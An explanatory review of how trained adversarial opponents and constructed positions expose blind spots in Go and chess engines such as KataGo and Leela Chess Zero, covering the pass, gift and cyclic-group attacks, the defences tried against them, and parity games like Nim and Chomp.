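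We don't know whether the week of training helped or harmed KataGo's ordinary play. In the release notes, KataGo's *Igo Hatsuyoron 120 Special Net*, the developer had not tested this but expected the network to remain superhuman, though probably weaker than the standard one. It would be more useful to test the network on other problems with large capturing races or a hanezeki. Improvement there would suggest that KataGo had learned something general about those weaknesses, whereas improvement on problem 120 alone could come from learning one position very thoroughly. The developer listed a more general remedy as an open question.

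### Adding known blind spots to ordinary training

A week of training for every difficult position would be impractical, so KataGo's developer later mixed a small number of positions from human games and other outside sources into general self-play. The share varied between 5 and 10 per cent during training, according to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the notes to a set of test networks. KataGo still plays the training games and produces all the training data itself.

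The notes describe two ways to use such positions. KataGo can start a game from one, which gives it practice with a configuration that its own play would not reach. A position can also carry a hint, a possible good move to which the policy gives a low probability. The search then raises that move's prior and examines it more deeply. If the move is good, the policy learns from the visits it receives, and if it is bad, the hint does little harm. The hint doesn't label the move as correct, but training no longer has to rely on random noise to pick it out from hundreds of others.

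One early target was the flying dagger, a very complicated corner sequence, which the developer hoped the new networks would handle much better. He also warned that some of them might be slightly weaker than their predecessors against other KataGo networks, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom arise in those games. He expected the benefit to show against different opponents but had not yet measured it. This could explain why ordinary self-play leaves these gaps, since closing them may not help a network beat its earlier versions.

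KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a later example, a network that the developer trained for a few months in 2023 on varied 9 by 9 positions, including large collections that the main networks had badly misjudged. It became one of the strongest KataGo networks at that size, even compared with newer ones, but it could no longer evaluate other board sizes accurately. The main training run mixes its special positions with ordinary games, and since December 2022 these have included positions from cyclic attacks, according to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*.

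Work on fixing particular misjudgements continued in 2025. Someone has to notice a mistake before this method can be used, and a hint also requires a candidate for the right move. For problem 120, the amateurs had supplied thousands of positions from years of analysis before KataGo played its first training game on it.

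## Trained opponents that beat KataGo without a cyclic group

In most of the tests so far, someone chose or constructed the position. A trained opponent starts from an empty board and has to cause the engine's mistake with ordinary moves, so it can find weaknesses that nobody has thought to test.

An adversarial policy is an opponent that learns by playing many games against a frozen copy of one engine. It trains only on its own moves, so it learns to beat that engine rather than imitate it. Wang and colleagues check that amateurs can beat the attacker and measure how much computation it needed, because using more computation to train a stronger Go program would not count as an attack. Earlier researchers had used adversarial policies against simulated robots, which were not superhuman. Most of the effective attacks on KataGo capture a cyclic group, but a few work differently.

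### Passing too early

The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained wins in four steps:

1. The attacker takes one corner and leaves other stones scattered around the rest of the board, which KataGo controls.
2. KataGo's network estimates that it is far ahead, and KataGo passes with the scattered stones still on the board.
3. The attacker passes as well, which ends the game.
4. The scoring program gives the attacker its corner but gives KataGo nothing for the areas that still contain enemy stones.

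Suppose KataGo's stones enclose 150 points. Five of those points hold dead enemy stones, and the other 145 are empty and connected. If KataGo captures the five stones, it scores all 150 points. If both players pass before it captures them, the empty points count for neither side because they touch stones of both colours, and the attacker scores five points for its dead stones. KataGo could have won by playing on.

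The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9 per cent) against KataGo's strongest network at the time, which played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo lost all 247 games in which it passed and won the other three.

KataGo's value output was badly wrong in these games. After its last move, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent and predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average, but the attacker was one move from winning by an average of 86 points. The attacker's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so predicting them is not too hard for a neural network. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged these games because they look so different from its self-play games.

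Some versions of KataGo made this mistake even against unskilled opponents. When neither side searched, an older network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. The newest network lost almost half its games as Black to a program that played random moves near the edge, though White's bonus for moving second usually decided those games. The trained attacker won as either colour, often by more than 50 points. It was also so specialised that it won only about 22 per cent of its games against the older network.

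The pass attack stopped working once KataGo searched with at least 32 visits. With eight visits, KataGo lost 15 per cent of its games to an attacker that expected it to move without search, and 88 per cent to one that simulated its search correctly. With 16 visits, even the second attacker won only 8 per cent. Search probably helps because two passes end the game, so a search that tries them gets the actual result instead of relying on the network's estimate. KataGo needs about 128 visits to play at a superhuman level, so the attack exposes a weakness in the network but doesn't beat KataGo at superhuman strength.

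### A rule against passing, and the weakness it created

Wang and colleagues removed the failure by restricting when KataGo may pass. It may pass only if it has no legal moves left outside the territory enclosed by its *pass-alive* groups, which the opponent could not capture even with any number of moves in a row. KataGo also may not play inside that territory, because it could eventually lose the territory by filling it in.

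The attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the restricted KataGo, which confirms that its earlier wins came from KataGo passing early. The restriction barely affected KataGo's strength. The restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The restriction does make KataGo annoying to play against, because KataGo keeps playing long after the result is clear.

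It also creates a new weakness in a seki, a stand-off where whichever side attacks first loses its stones. Passing is often the right move. In one example, KataGo is ahead, with a seki in the corner and every other fight settled. The ordinary version with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points. The restricted version has to play into the seki, loses its stones and ends up 25.5 points behind.

Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained another opponent against the restricted KataGo, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random parameters. The new opponent repeatedly set up such sekis and won, but it lost to ordinary KataGo. This is a second way to win without a cyclic group, but the weakness comes from the added rule, not from anything KataGo learned.

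### Did KataGo really lose?

Lan and colleagues object that people would normally remove the dead stones before counting, and by that standard KataGo wins the games it lost to the pass attack. Others suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned, or been configured, to play like a human.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. They had turned off the optional features for playing against people, including one that encourages passing when the game is nearly over. KataGo's network also receives the rules as input, so it had the information needed to identify passing as a mistake.

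KataGo's training varied the rules from game to game. Its developer estimated that games with the exact rules used in the test made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent ignoring differences that shouldn't matter here. According to Wang and colleagues, no other set of rules was more common. The network was therefore trained on many games with this kind of scoring.

Before counting the score, the program removed dead stones from territory enclosed by pass-alive groups. This didn't help KataGo because such territory can have at most one point that isn't adjacent to the enclosing stones. A large open area doesn't qualify, however hopeless the enemy stones inside it are.

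The pass attack exposes a real failure, because an engine's job is to win under the rules it receives, and a person who knew those rules would have captured a few more stones before passing. KataGo's developer independently confirmed the vulnerability. But the attack is a poor example of an engine misreading the position. Lan and colleagues are right that the attacker did not outplay KataGo in the ordinary sense, and a referee at a human tournament would give KataGo the game. The next attack doesn't depend on how people count dead stones.

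### Two stones for one

Tseng and colleagues trained what they call the gift attack against the network that was KataGo's strongest at the end of 2023. That network had already trained on cyclic positions for a year. To encourage a different kind of attack, they started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' attacker that had not yet learned to exploit cyclic groups.

The attack uses a pattern that Go players call *sending two, returning one*. One side lets the opponent capture two stones, then captures the single stone that took them, which restores the earlier position. Taille's *Example of superko complexity* shows a corner where this can happen. The simpler example below shows how the pattern can revive a dead group.

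A group is safe if it has two eyes, which are separate enclosed spaces that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. Suppose Black, the attacker, has stones at D2, E2, F2, G2, H2, F1 and H1, along the bottom edge. Safe white stones, including those at B1 and C2, surround the group, and White also has a stone at D1. The points C1, E1 and G1 are empty. Black has one eye, at G1, and White's stone at D1 prevents a second. If Black plays E1, White captures the group by playing G1. Black cannot play C1, since a stone there would have no liberties. The group is dead, and White does not need to play any more moves to kill it.

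KataGo, playing White, makes the mistake:

1. White plays E1, which adds a second stone to the one at D1. Their only liberty is C1.
2. Black plays C1 and captures both stones.
3. White wants to play D1 and capture the stone at C1. That would restore the position from before the first move, so the superko rule forbids it, and White has to play somewhere else.
4. Black plays D1 and now has eyes at E1 and G1, so the dead group is alive.

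White could legally recapture after changing the board elsewhere, but Black needs only one turn to save the group. A person would avoid the problem by not giving up the stones. If White played here at all, the right move would be C1, which connects the stone at D1 to safety. Tseng and colleagues say that in the actual games, KataGo could likewise have connected at the point where the attacker captured.

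The superko rule has two common versions. The positional version, which KataGo faced in these games, forbids any repeated board. The situational version forbids a repeated board only if the same player is to move. In the forum thread *Positions where PSK and SSK yield different results?*, a player called asura says that for this pattern the choice of version affects the possible variations but not the result. That holds in the example if White plays correctly, since the black group is dead under both versions. But after White's mistake, the choice matters a lot. Under the situational version, White could recapture at D1 because Black would then be to move, and White would have lost only a turn by the mistake.

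KataGo's mistake is strange because it trained with superko rules and its network has an input that marks the moves they forbid. But that input marks only moves that are illegal in the current position. When KataGo gives up the stones, the recapture is two moves away, so the network or the search has to predict that it will be illegal. Even without superko, KataGo would have gained nothing by giving up the stones.

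### How often the gift attack works

The attacker won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman at 64 visits or more, so the gift attack, unlike the pass attack, beats KataGo at superhuman strength. Training the attacker, including the early version it started from, took about 6 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

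During training, the researchers had to close another loophole. Before the attacker discovered the gift, it learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit with long *ko* fights, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone. The training program scored these unfinished games as they stood, so the attacker could have benefited from stalling in a position that would lose if play continued. At one point, 59 per cent of games reached the limit. The researchers reduced this to 22 per cent by counting such games as losses, then to zero by penalising them more than any normal loss.

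The gift attack succeeded less often as KataGo's search budget grew, and its success fell faster than that of the best cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues compare such declines with what happens when KataGo plays a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. By that standard, extra search is fairly effective against the gift attack.

It is still unclear why 512 visits were not enough, since the mistake is only a few moves deep. The network may continue to evaluate the attacker's group as dead after the capture, so that the search rarely explores the moves that bring it back to life. One could test this by playing the gift for KataGo and evaluating the board after each of the next few moves, but nobody has published such a test.

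The attacker did worse against most other KataGo networks. Either those networks didn't have the weakness or the attacker had learned to steer only one network into it. KataGo's developer favours the second explanation because he found that older networks also misjudged positions from the attacker's games. A network can therefore be safe from this attacker and still have the blind spot.

In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Against a network from May 2024, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, so its true success rate is probably below 2 per cent. The new network had the same design as the old one, so design can't explain the improvement, but some of it could come from the additional ordinary training.

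This shows that KataGo learned to handle one fixed opponent, which Tseng and colleagues generally found takes little compute. The result would be stronger if the gift attacker had then trained against the May network and still failed. The researchers did train a new opponent against that network, and it won with a cyclic attack. But they started from an opponent that already used cyclic attacks, so training was unlikely to push it toward another version of the gift. It is still unknown whether KataGo has learned to avoid the pattern in general or only in the positions this attacker tended to create.

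### No comparable opponent in chess

Nobody appears to have published a trained opponent that beats Leela Chess Zero in this way. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reviews such attacks and names two trained exploiters of game-playing programs, neither of them trained against Leela. One is Wang and colleagues' attacker. The other learned to beat a private copy of AlphaZero. By Wang and colleagues' account, it won 90 per cent of games when the copy played without search and 65 per cent when the copy had 800 visits. They estimate that, with 800 visits, the copy's strength was between that of a top-300 human Go player and slightly superhuman.

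The lack of an example in chess is weak evidence that Leela is safe, because there is no record of a serious attempt that failed. Leela's program and networks are public, so an attacker could query them as Wang and colleagues' attacker queried KataGo's. Wang and colleagues say their method should work with any AlphaZero-style program, but they acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable.

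Chess may well be harder to attack. In Go, an attacker can play badly for a hundred moves and make up the loss by capturing one large group. A chess player who falls far behind usually has fewer ways to recover, and an attacker that plays soundly will mostly draw. An experiment on chess should therefore count draws as well as wins. An opponent that loses to amateurs but regularly draws with Leela would also reveal a blind spot.

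### Search that expects mistakes

The closest work on Leela, *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), introduces a search method for odds chess that changes how the engine models its opponent. In odds chess, one side starts without a knight, rook or queen. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply about as well as the engine would. This assumption works poorly for a side that starts a queen down, because every move loses against perfect replies and the search therefore gives little preference to moves that set problems for a weaker player.

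Search-contempt searches the opponent's replies normally until a position has received a set number of visits, then keeps choosing replies in the proportions reached by that point. If the limit is five, and three visits went to one reply and two to another, later simulations choose the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, even if deeper search shows that both are mistakes. The engine searches its own moves as usual, so it looks for moves that work well against an opponent who sees only a little way ahead.

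In games where Leela started without its queen against a fixed opponent, ordinary search won 35 per cent with 800 visits but only 25 per cent with 20,000. Search-contempt, a new method, won 58 per cent with 800 visits and 82 per cent with 20,000. More visits had made ordinary search overestimate how well the opponent would reply, and search-contempt corrected this.

Like search-contempt, Wang and colleagues' attacker predicts KataGo's replies using a version of the engine without search. But search-contempt doesn't train against a particular engine, and its success against weaker opponents is not evidence of a blind spot in Leela. It is more relevant as a possible defence, because when both sides use it in self-play, each steers towards positions that a very short search misjudges. Joshi describes this as the engine attacking its own errors.

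In one such game, White could have kept the position level with a quiet rook move. With a limit of five visits, search-contempt pushed a pawn to d6 instead. The network evaluated the resulting position as 0.004, almost equal, but the correct evaluation was about −0.82, close to a loss for White. Ordinary self-play would have avoided the pawn push, so this position would not have been in the network's training data. Joshi proposes that training on games like this could make engines harder to attack, but did not train a network on them or test one against an attacker.

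The method can supply useful corrections only for errors that the engine's full search can detect, and that search used 1,000 visits in Joshi's self-play games. KataGo's early pass would qualify, since 32 visits are enough to prevent it. The gift might also qualify with a larger search budget, since the attack weakens with more search. But both attackers reach their positions through long stretches of play that no strong player would choose, and search-contempt departs from good moves only when its search predicts a gain. It could therefore miss the same positions that ordinary self-play misses.

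## What these failures share with the cyclic-group exploit

Researchers have studied the cyclic-group exploit more closely than any other failure of these engines, and no published defence has stopped it. Comparing the other failures with it requires knowing how more search, more training and a different network design affect the exploit.

### How the exploit has held up

The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo's strongest 2022 network at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware.

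In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using cyclic positions to start some of its self-play games. These games made up 0.08 per cent of the total at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. This stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. But after more training against that network, the attacker was winning again with a slightly different cyclic attack.

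Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks in the same way and tested two defences of their own. They trained a KataGo network and its attacker in turn for nine rounds, and separately built a new engine with a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network. They estimate that this engine plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits.

The table shows how often an attacker trained against each network won. The figure for December 2023 at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' blog post about the work.

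| Target | Visits | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer engine | 65,536 | 78% |

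The attackers were trained differently, so the rise from 27 to 56 per cent doesn't show that KataGo got worse between December 2023 and May 2024.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo. According to *Transfer*, a page on the project's website, the original attacker won 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1 per cent against Leela Zero without training against either. These rates are low, but even amateurs beat the attacker, so a sound engine should never lose to it. Wu also entered cyclic positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them.

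People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's game records. *Human games* reports that he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games on a public server and Leela Zero in 6 of 9 at 4,096 visits. He also won a game after giving the KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap, which would be enough for a human professional to beat anyone.

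KataGo's vulnerability in 2026 is less clear. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of features will always be missing from the training data. KataGo's training site announced the first official release with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving self-play to transformers in late August. The strongest network it lists is now a transformer. The announcements mention no tests against cyclic attacks, and nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks. Tseng and colleagues' result suggests switching to transformers won't be enough to protect KataGo.

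### The cases side by side

"Not shown" in the table means that nobody has demonstrated it, which in most cases is because nobody has tried.

| Failure | Can a novice see it? | Does search remove it? | Can an opponent force it? | Which engines? | Does training on examples fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic groups | Usually | No | Yes | Every Go engine tested | Only against known attackers |
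| Added stones in Go | Amateurs usually can | Largely, but no rates above 50 visits | Not shown | Four Go engines | Untested |
| Equivalent chess positions | The contradiction, but often not the right answer | Slowly | Not shown | Leela and Stockfish, for different reasons | Untested |
| Ladders | Yes | Partly | Sometimes, in older engines | Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, rarely KataGo | Slowly; extra inputs work better |
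| Fortresses | Often | Seldom | Sometimes, in older engines | AZ, Leela, Stockfish | Yes, but little carries over to new structures |
| Solved endgames | Sometimes | Nearly always in chess, less often in Go | Not shown | Leela, Stockfish, KataGo | Untested in these engines |
| Composed problems | No | Often, with enough visits | Not shown | Leela, Stockfish, Leela Zero, KataGo | Yes for one problem, but not for a close variation |
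| Passing too early | Yes, if they know the rules | Yes, at 32 visits | Yes | Tested only in KataGo | Untested; a rule against passing worked |
| Gift attack | Probably | Partly | Yes | Tested only in KataGo | Yes, against the known attacker |

Fortresses resemble cyclic groups most closely. A person can often see the answer, a hundredfold increase in search barely helped AZ, and training on some structures taught it almost nothing about others. The main difference is that nobody has trained an opponent to steer a chess engine into a fortress. The pass and gift attacks are the only other failures that a trained opponent has exploited, but search is a much better defense against them.

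Researchers have proposed several causes for these failures, and more than one can be right. For instance, a shortage of training examples could explain why a network misjudges a position, while a flaw in the search could explain why the engine doesn't correct the mistake.

### Too few examples in self-play

In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum discussion of the exploit, Wu estimates that a large cyclic group whose survival is in doubt arises naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. He says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. Within two months of KataGo's first self-play games from cyclic positions, its evaluations of many of these positions had changed dramatically. This is good evidence that a shortage of examples was part of the problem.

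The same explanation fits Penrose's chess positions, which AlphaZero learned to evaluate once its training games started from them. It also fits the *hanezeki* in problem 120 and the boards full of scattered stones where KataGo passed too early.

It fits the gift attack less well. In a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu writes that the shape used in the gift attack is fairly common in real games but usually harmless, because the moves come in a different order. Positions where the superko rule changes the result are rare, and he found that the network's outputs for them did not vary with the version of the rule. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless but did not learn the exception.

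An unfamiliar position does not always cause a mistake. Randomly generated boards without pawns are probably very rare in Leela's training, yet Leela almost always gave roughly the same evaluation to rotated and reflected versions of the same board.

Training on many more examples has not been enough to remove the cyclic-group weakness. In the nine-round experiment, 18 per cent of the network's training games were against the latest attacker, more than 200 times the share of cyclic games that KataGo started with. The final network beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42 per cent of its games to the last one, even at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also used less than 5 per cent of the computation spent on the network to train an attacker that had not played any of the intermediate networks. This attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

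Wu thinks the exploit works because cyclic positions come in too many varieties. The ring can be large or small, with or without an eye. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may or may not be racing to capture another group outside. He lists about ten such features. Even two possibilities for each would give 1,024 combinations, and an attacker needs only one that the network gets wrong. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces many examples of them.

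A commenter in the earlier discussion predicted that a network trained against attacks in one corner might learn to defend against rings there, then forget this when the attacker moved to another corner, and so on indefinitely. This did not happen in the nine-round experiment. Later networks kept beating earlier attackers, though their training data still included games against those attackers. The networks instead failed to apply what they had learned to new variations.

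### A shortcut in place of the general rule

Wu has proposed a more specific cause. A convolutional network could naturally count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. A stone might receive a count of three from the east, add one liberty of its own and pass four to the west. This works when the group has ends, but in a ring the count can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again, so a ring with six liberties might appear to have 12. This would make the ring look safer than it is, which is the mistake KataGo makes.

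A programmer would prevent double counting by keeping a list of the points already counted. A network would have to learn something equivalent, which is harder, and ordinary games almost never require it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they appear in nearly every game and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

There is good evidence that the closed ring matters. When Wu edited many of the misjudged positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed ring but the group inside remained trapped, the error disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared a board that had a closed ring with one that differed by a single stone and had no closed ring. A few channels in layer 26 of KataGo's network responded very differently to the two boards. Training on cyclic positions had changed the same channels in a similar way.

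It is less certain that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes. The forum poster doubted that this could be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, which supports his view that the ring is what matters. But this doesn't show what the network computes, and Wu was only somewhat more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea.

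In the Go Magic interview he gives another example of a rule that could fail. To tell whether an eye is real, players look at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually force the group to fill it. But a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that both look false, because the stones around each eye are also connected the other way round the loop. Players call this a two-headed dragon. It confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it quickly once it's explained.

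The transformer engine was a test of whether convolution causes the weakness. A transformer doesn't have to pass a count from stone to stone, yet the engine lost 78 per cent of its games. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, though a transformer could learn a different shortcut that also fails on rings of stones.

Ju and colleagues found that adding transformer blocks to a convolutional network reduced an attacker's success rate from about 70 to 24 per cent in a test based on 24 games with cyclic patterns, but that attacker had trained against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues' transformer engine lost only 2.5 per cent of games to the original attacker at 512 visits, but it did worse after they trained the attacker against it.

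Shortcuts explain several other failures well. Leela Zero's network has a separate indicator for ladders in each diagonal direction and evaluates ladders of unusual length poorly. A preference for extra material works in most chess games but fails in a fortress. In the gift attack, KataGo seems to treat a usually harmless shape as always harmless. Shortcuts are a less helpful explanation for Leela Chess Zero's few remaining mistakes in four-piece endgames, which have no obvious rule in common.

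The shortcut explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, since almost any repeated error can be attributed to some shortcut. A better test is a game whose general rule is known exactly, so that researchers can check whether the network learned that rule.

### Nim

Nim is such a game. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary, one under another. With heaps of three, four and five counters:

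3 = 011  
4 = 100  
5 = 101

The player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of ones, and winning otherwise. Here the left and right columns have two ones each, but the middle column has one, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of three, which leaves heaps of one (001), four (100) and five (101) and makes every column even. Any reply changes a single heap and makes at least one column odd, after which the first player can make them all even again.

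Neural networks have difficulty learning parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Suppose a game of Nim has 100 heaps with at most one counter each. The player to move wins if the number of remaining counters is odd. If one heap is hidden, seeing the other 99 doesn't help you tell who is winning, so a rough rule can be worthless. In chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives you a fair idea of who is winning, so a network can improve gradually by learning rough rules.

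In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game began with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added heaps of 11 and 13. The program used 50 to 100 visits per move and a recurrent network, which reads the heaps in sequence.

The value output identified the winner in about 90 per cent of positions with five heaps, a little over 60 per cent with six, and about 50 per cent with seven, which is no better than guessing. With seven heaps, the policy's top-ranked move was also little better than a random choice. Yet the seven-heap program kept improving against its earlier versions for about 420 rounds of training before it levelled off. Self-play can make progress towards what Zhou and Riis call a champion, which gets the best possible result from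 the normal starting position, without producing what they call an expert, which finds the best move in every position.

At the start of a five-heap game of Nim, the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, and the policy gives this move a probability of 97.9 per cent. Removing two counters from the heap of seven instead leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning move is then to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the policy gives a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses.

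The value output correctly rates the position after that move as lost, but the search doesn't find the winning move. The reported percentages imply that it visited the winning move only once in 65,536 visits and about nine times in more than four million. A plausible reason is that the value output also misjudged the winning move on that one visit, so the search rarely returned to it.

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on the five-heap game. In one, they replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. The tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy and chose the right move about twice as often as the network did. Their value accuracy was similar to the network's, so this experiment suggests that using a network mainly harmed the choice of moves.

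In the other, Zhou and Riis gave each player separate heaps. The best strategy is to take one counter at a time, and parity no longer matters. The network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training. But the new game is easier in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that parity was the only obstacle. They also acknowledge that a network that ignores the order of the heaps might do better.

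In a constructed chess position that works like a small game of Nim, Leela's policy gave 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. However, the value output rated the winning move higher, and the search chose it within a few visits. Parity therefore seems to be much less of a problem for Leela in practice than for the Nim program.

Nim shows that a program can get stronger through self-play without learning the rule that decides the game. Nim is weaker evidence about cyclic groups, because approximate liberty counts are useful in Go and KataGo improves when it trains on more positions with such groups.

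### Chomp and Connect Four

The July 2026 study of Chomp and Connect Four by Kong and colleagues is a similar test. In Chomp, each move removes a square and everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner square loses.

On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying every move on the opposite arm. No simple strategy is known for rectangular boards, but a solver can still find the winning moves by assigning each position a Grundy number, the smallest non-negative whole number not assigned to any position reachable in one move. A position is lost for the player to move if its number is zero, so a winning move is one that leaves the opponent at zero.

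In sample games on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, the program made a winning move whenever one existed. On a 9 by 10 board, it did so only 60.9 per cent of the time, and it made its first mistake on the opening move in all 60 games. The 9 by 10 board is smaller than the 10 by 10 one, so size alone can't explain the difference. The program may have learned the copying strategy, which doesn't work on rectangular boards, but nobody has examined the network to check.

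Adding an auxiliary signal from the solver to the training made full games perfect on the 10 by 11 board. On the 9 by 10 board, it raised the share of correct moves to 94.8 per cent, but only 34 of the 60 games were perfect.

The results were reversed on randomly chosen positions, with no mistakes in 34 positions on the 9 by 10 board but some on the 10 by 11 board. Kong and colleagues suggest that a program that plays perfectly may become brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. The samples are small, but this pattern resembles KataGo's difficulty with positions that strong players avoid.

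Ordinary self-play may fall short partly because it sometimes teaches the network the wrong value. In Connect Four, the player to move won 14 per cent of the positions that the solver rated as lost, because the opponent made a mistake. Each of those games trained the network to overrate a losing position. Games between two copies of KataGo that both misjudge a cyclic group could reinforce the error in the same way. But nobody has a solver that could supply exact answers for cyclic groups on a full Go board.

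### Search that starts from a wrong prior or value

A wrong prior or value estimate explains much of the engines' difficulty with composed problems, and why KataGo no longer captured at E1 on the altered Go board. It is also consistent with the chess and Go endgames in which more search led the engines to choose worse moves.

Zhou and Riis describe another case, from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12. White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a move to c2. Leela's policy gave this move 16.5 per cent and a check on a5 35.9 per cent, and the network's values for the two were almost the same. Leela searched for over a million visits without finding the mate. With a policy that high, the first move probably received plenty of visits, so the search must have neglected something later in the line. Zhou and Riis note that an ordinary alpha-beta search would typically find such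 a mate almost instantly.

A few dozen visits prevent the early pass, but other mistakes persist even with far more search. Wu found that in the gift attack, both the policy and the value output miss a sequence of only two or three moves, disagreeing with a commenter who suspected that the disaster lay too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Because the sequence is so short, search fixes the gift more easily than the cyclic attack.

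With a cyclic group, the capture can be many moves away, and the network misjudges the ring in most of the positions along the way, so averaging its evaluations during search doesn't correct the error. In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, while the attacker's estimate changed much more slowly. The attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

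This explanation only partly covers cyclic groups and fortresses. It shows how the network's mistake can survive search, even ten million visits in the case of cyclic groups, but not why the network makes it.

### Move history and board orientation

Some errors come from information in the network's input that is irrelevant to the position, such as the apparent order of the moves when KataGo missed the capture at E1. Leela's different evaluations of rotated boards are a related failure.

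This explanation doesn't fit Nim, where Zhou and Riis's network receives no move history and still fails. Kong and colleagues gave a Chomp network the three most recent boards instead of one. The share of correct moves fell from 60.9 to 48.3 per cent on the 9 by 10 board and stayed about the same on the 10 by 11 board, so missing history was not the main problem there.

Move history doesn't explain the cyclic-group exploit either. The attacker plays a whole game against KataGo, so the move record is genuine and includes KataGo's own choices. KataGo's network also sees only the last five moves, while the attack can take more than a hundred. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes an attacker that passes until it places its first stone at move 9. The researchers weren't sure why this helped, since the passes soon disappear from KataGo's input. They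 suggest that the unusual number of stones might make the board unfamiliar to KataGo, which would be an effect of its training data and not of the move history.

Board orientation is also an unlikely cause. By default, KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the position. This should remove much of any effect from orientation, but the attack still works.
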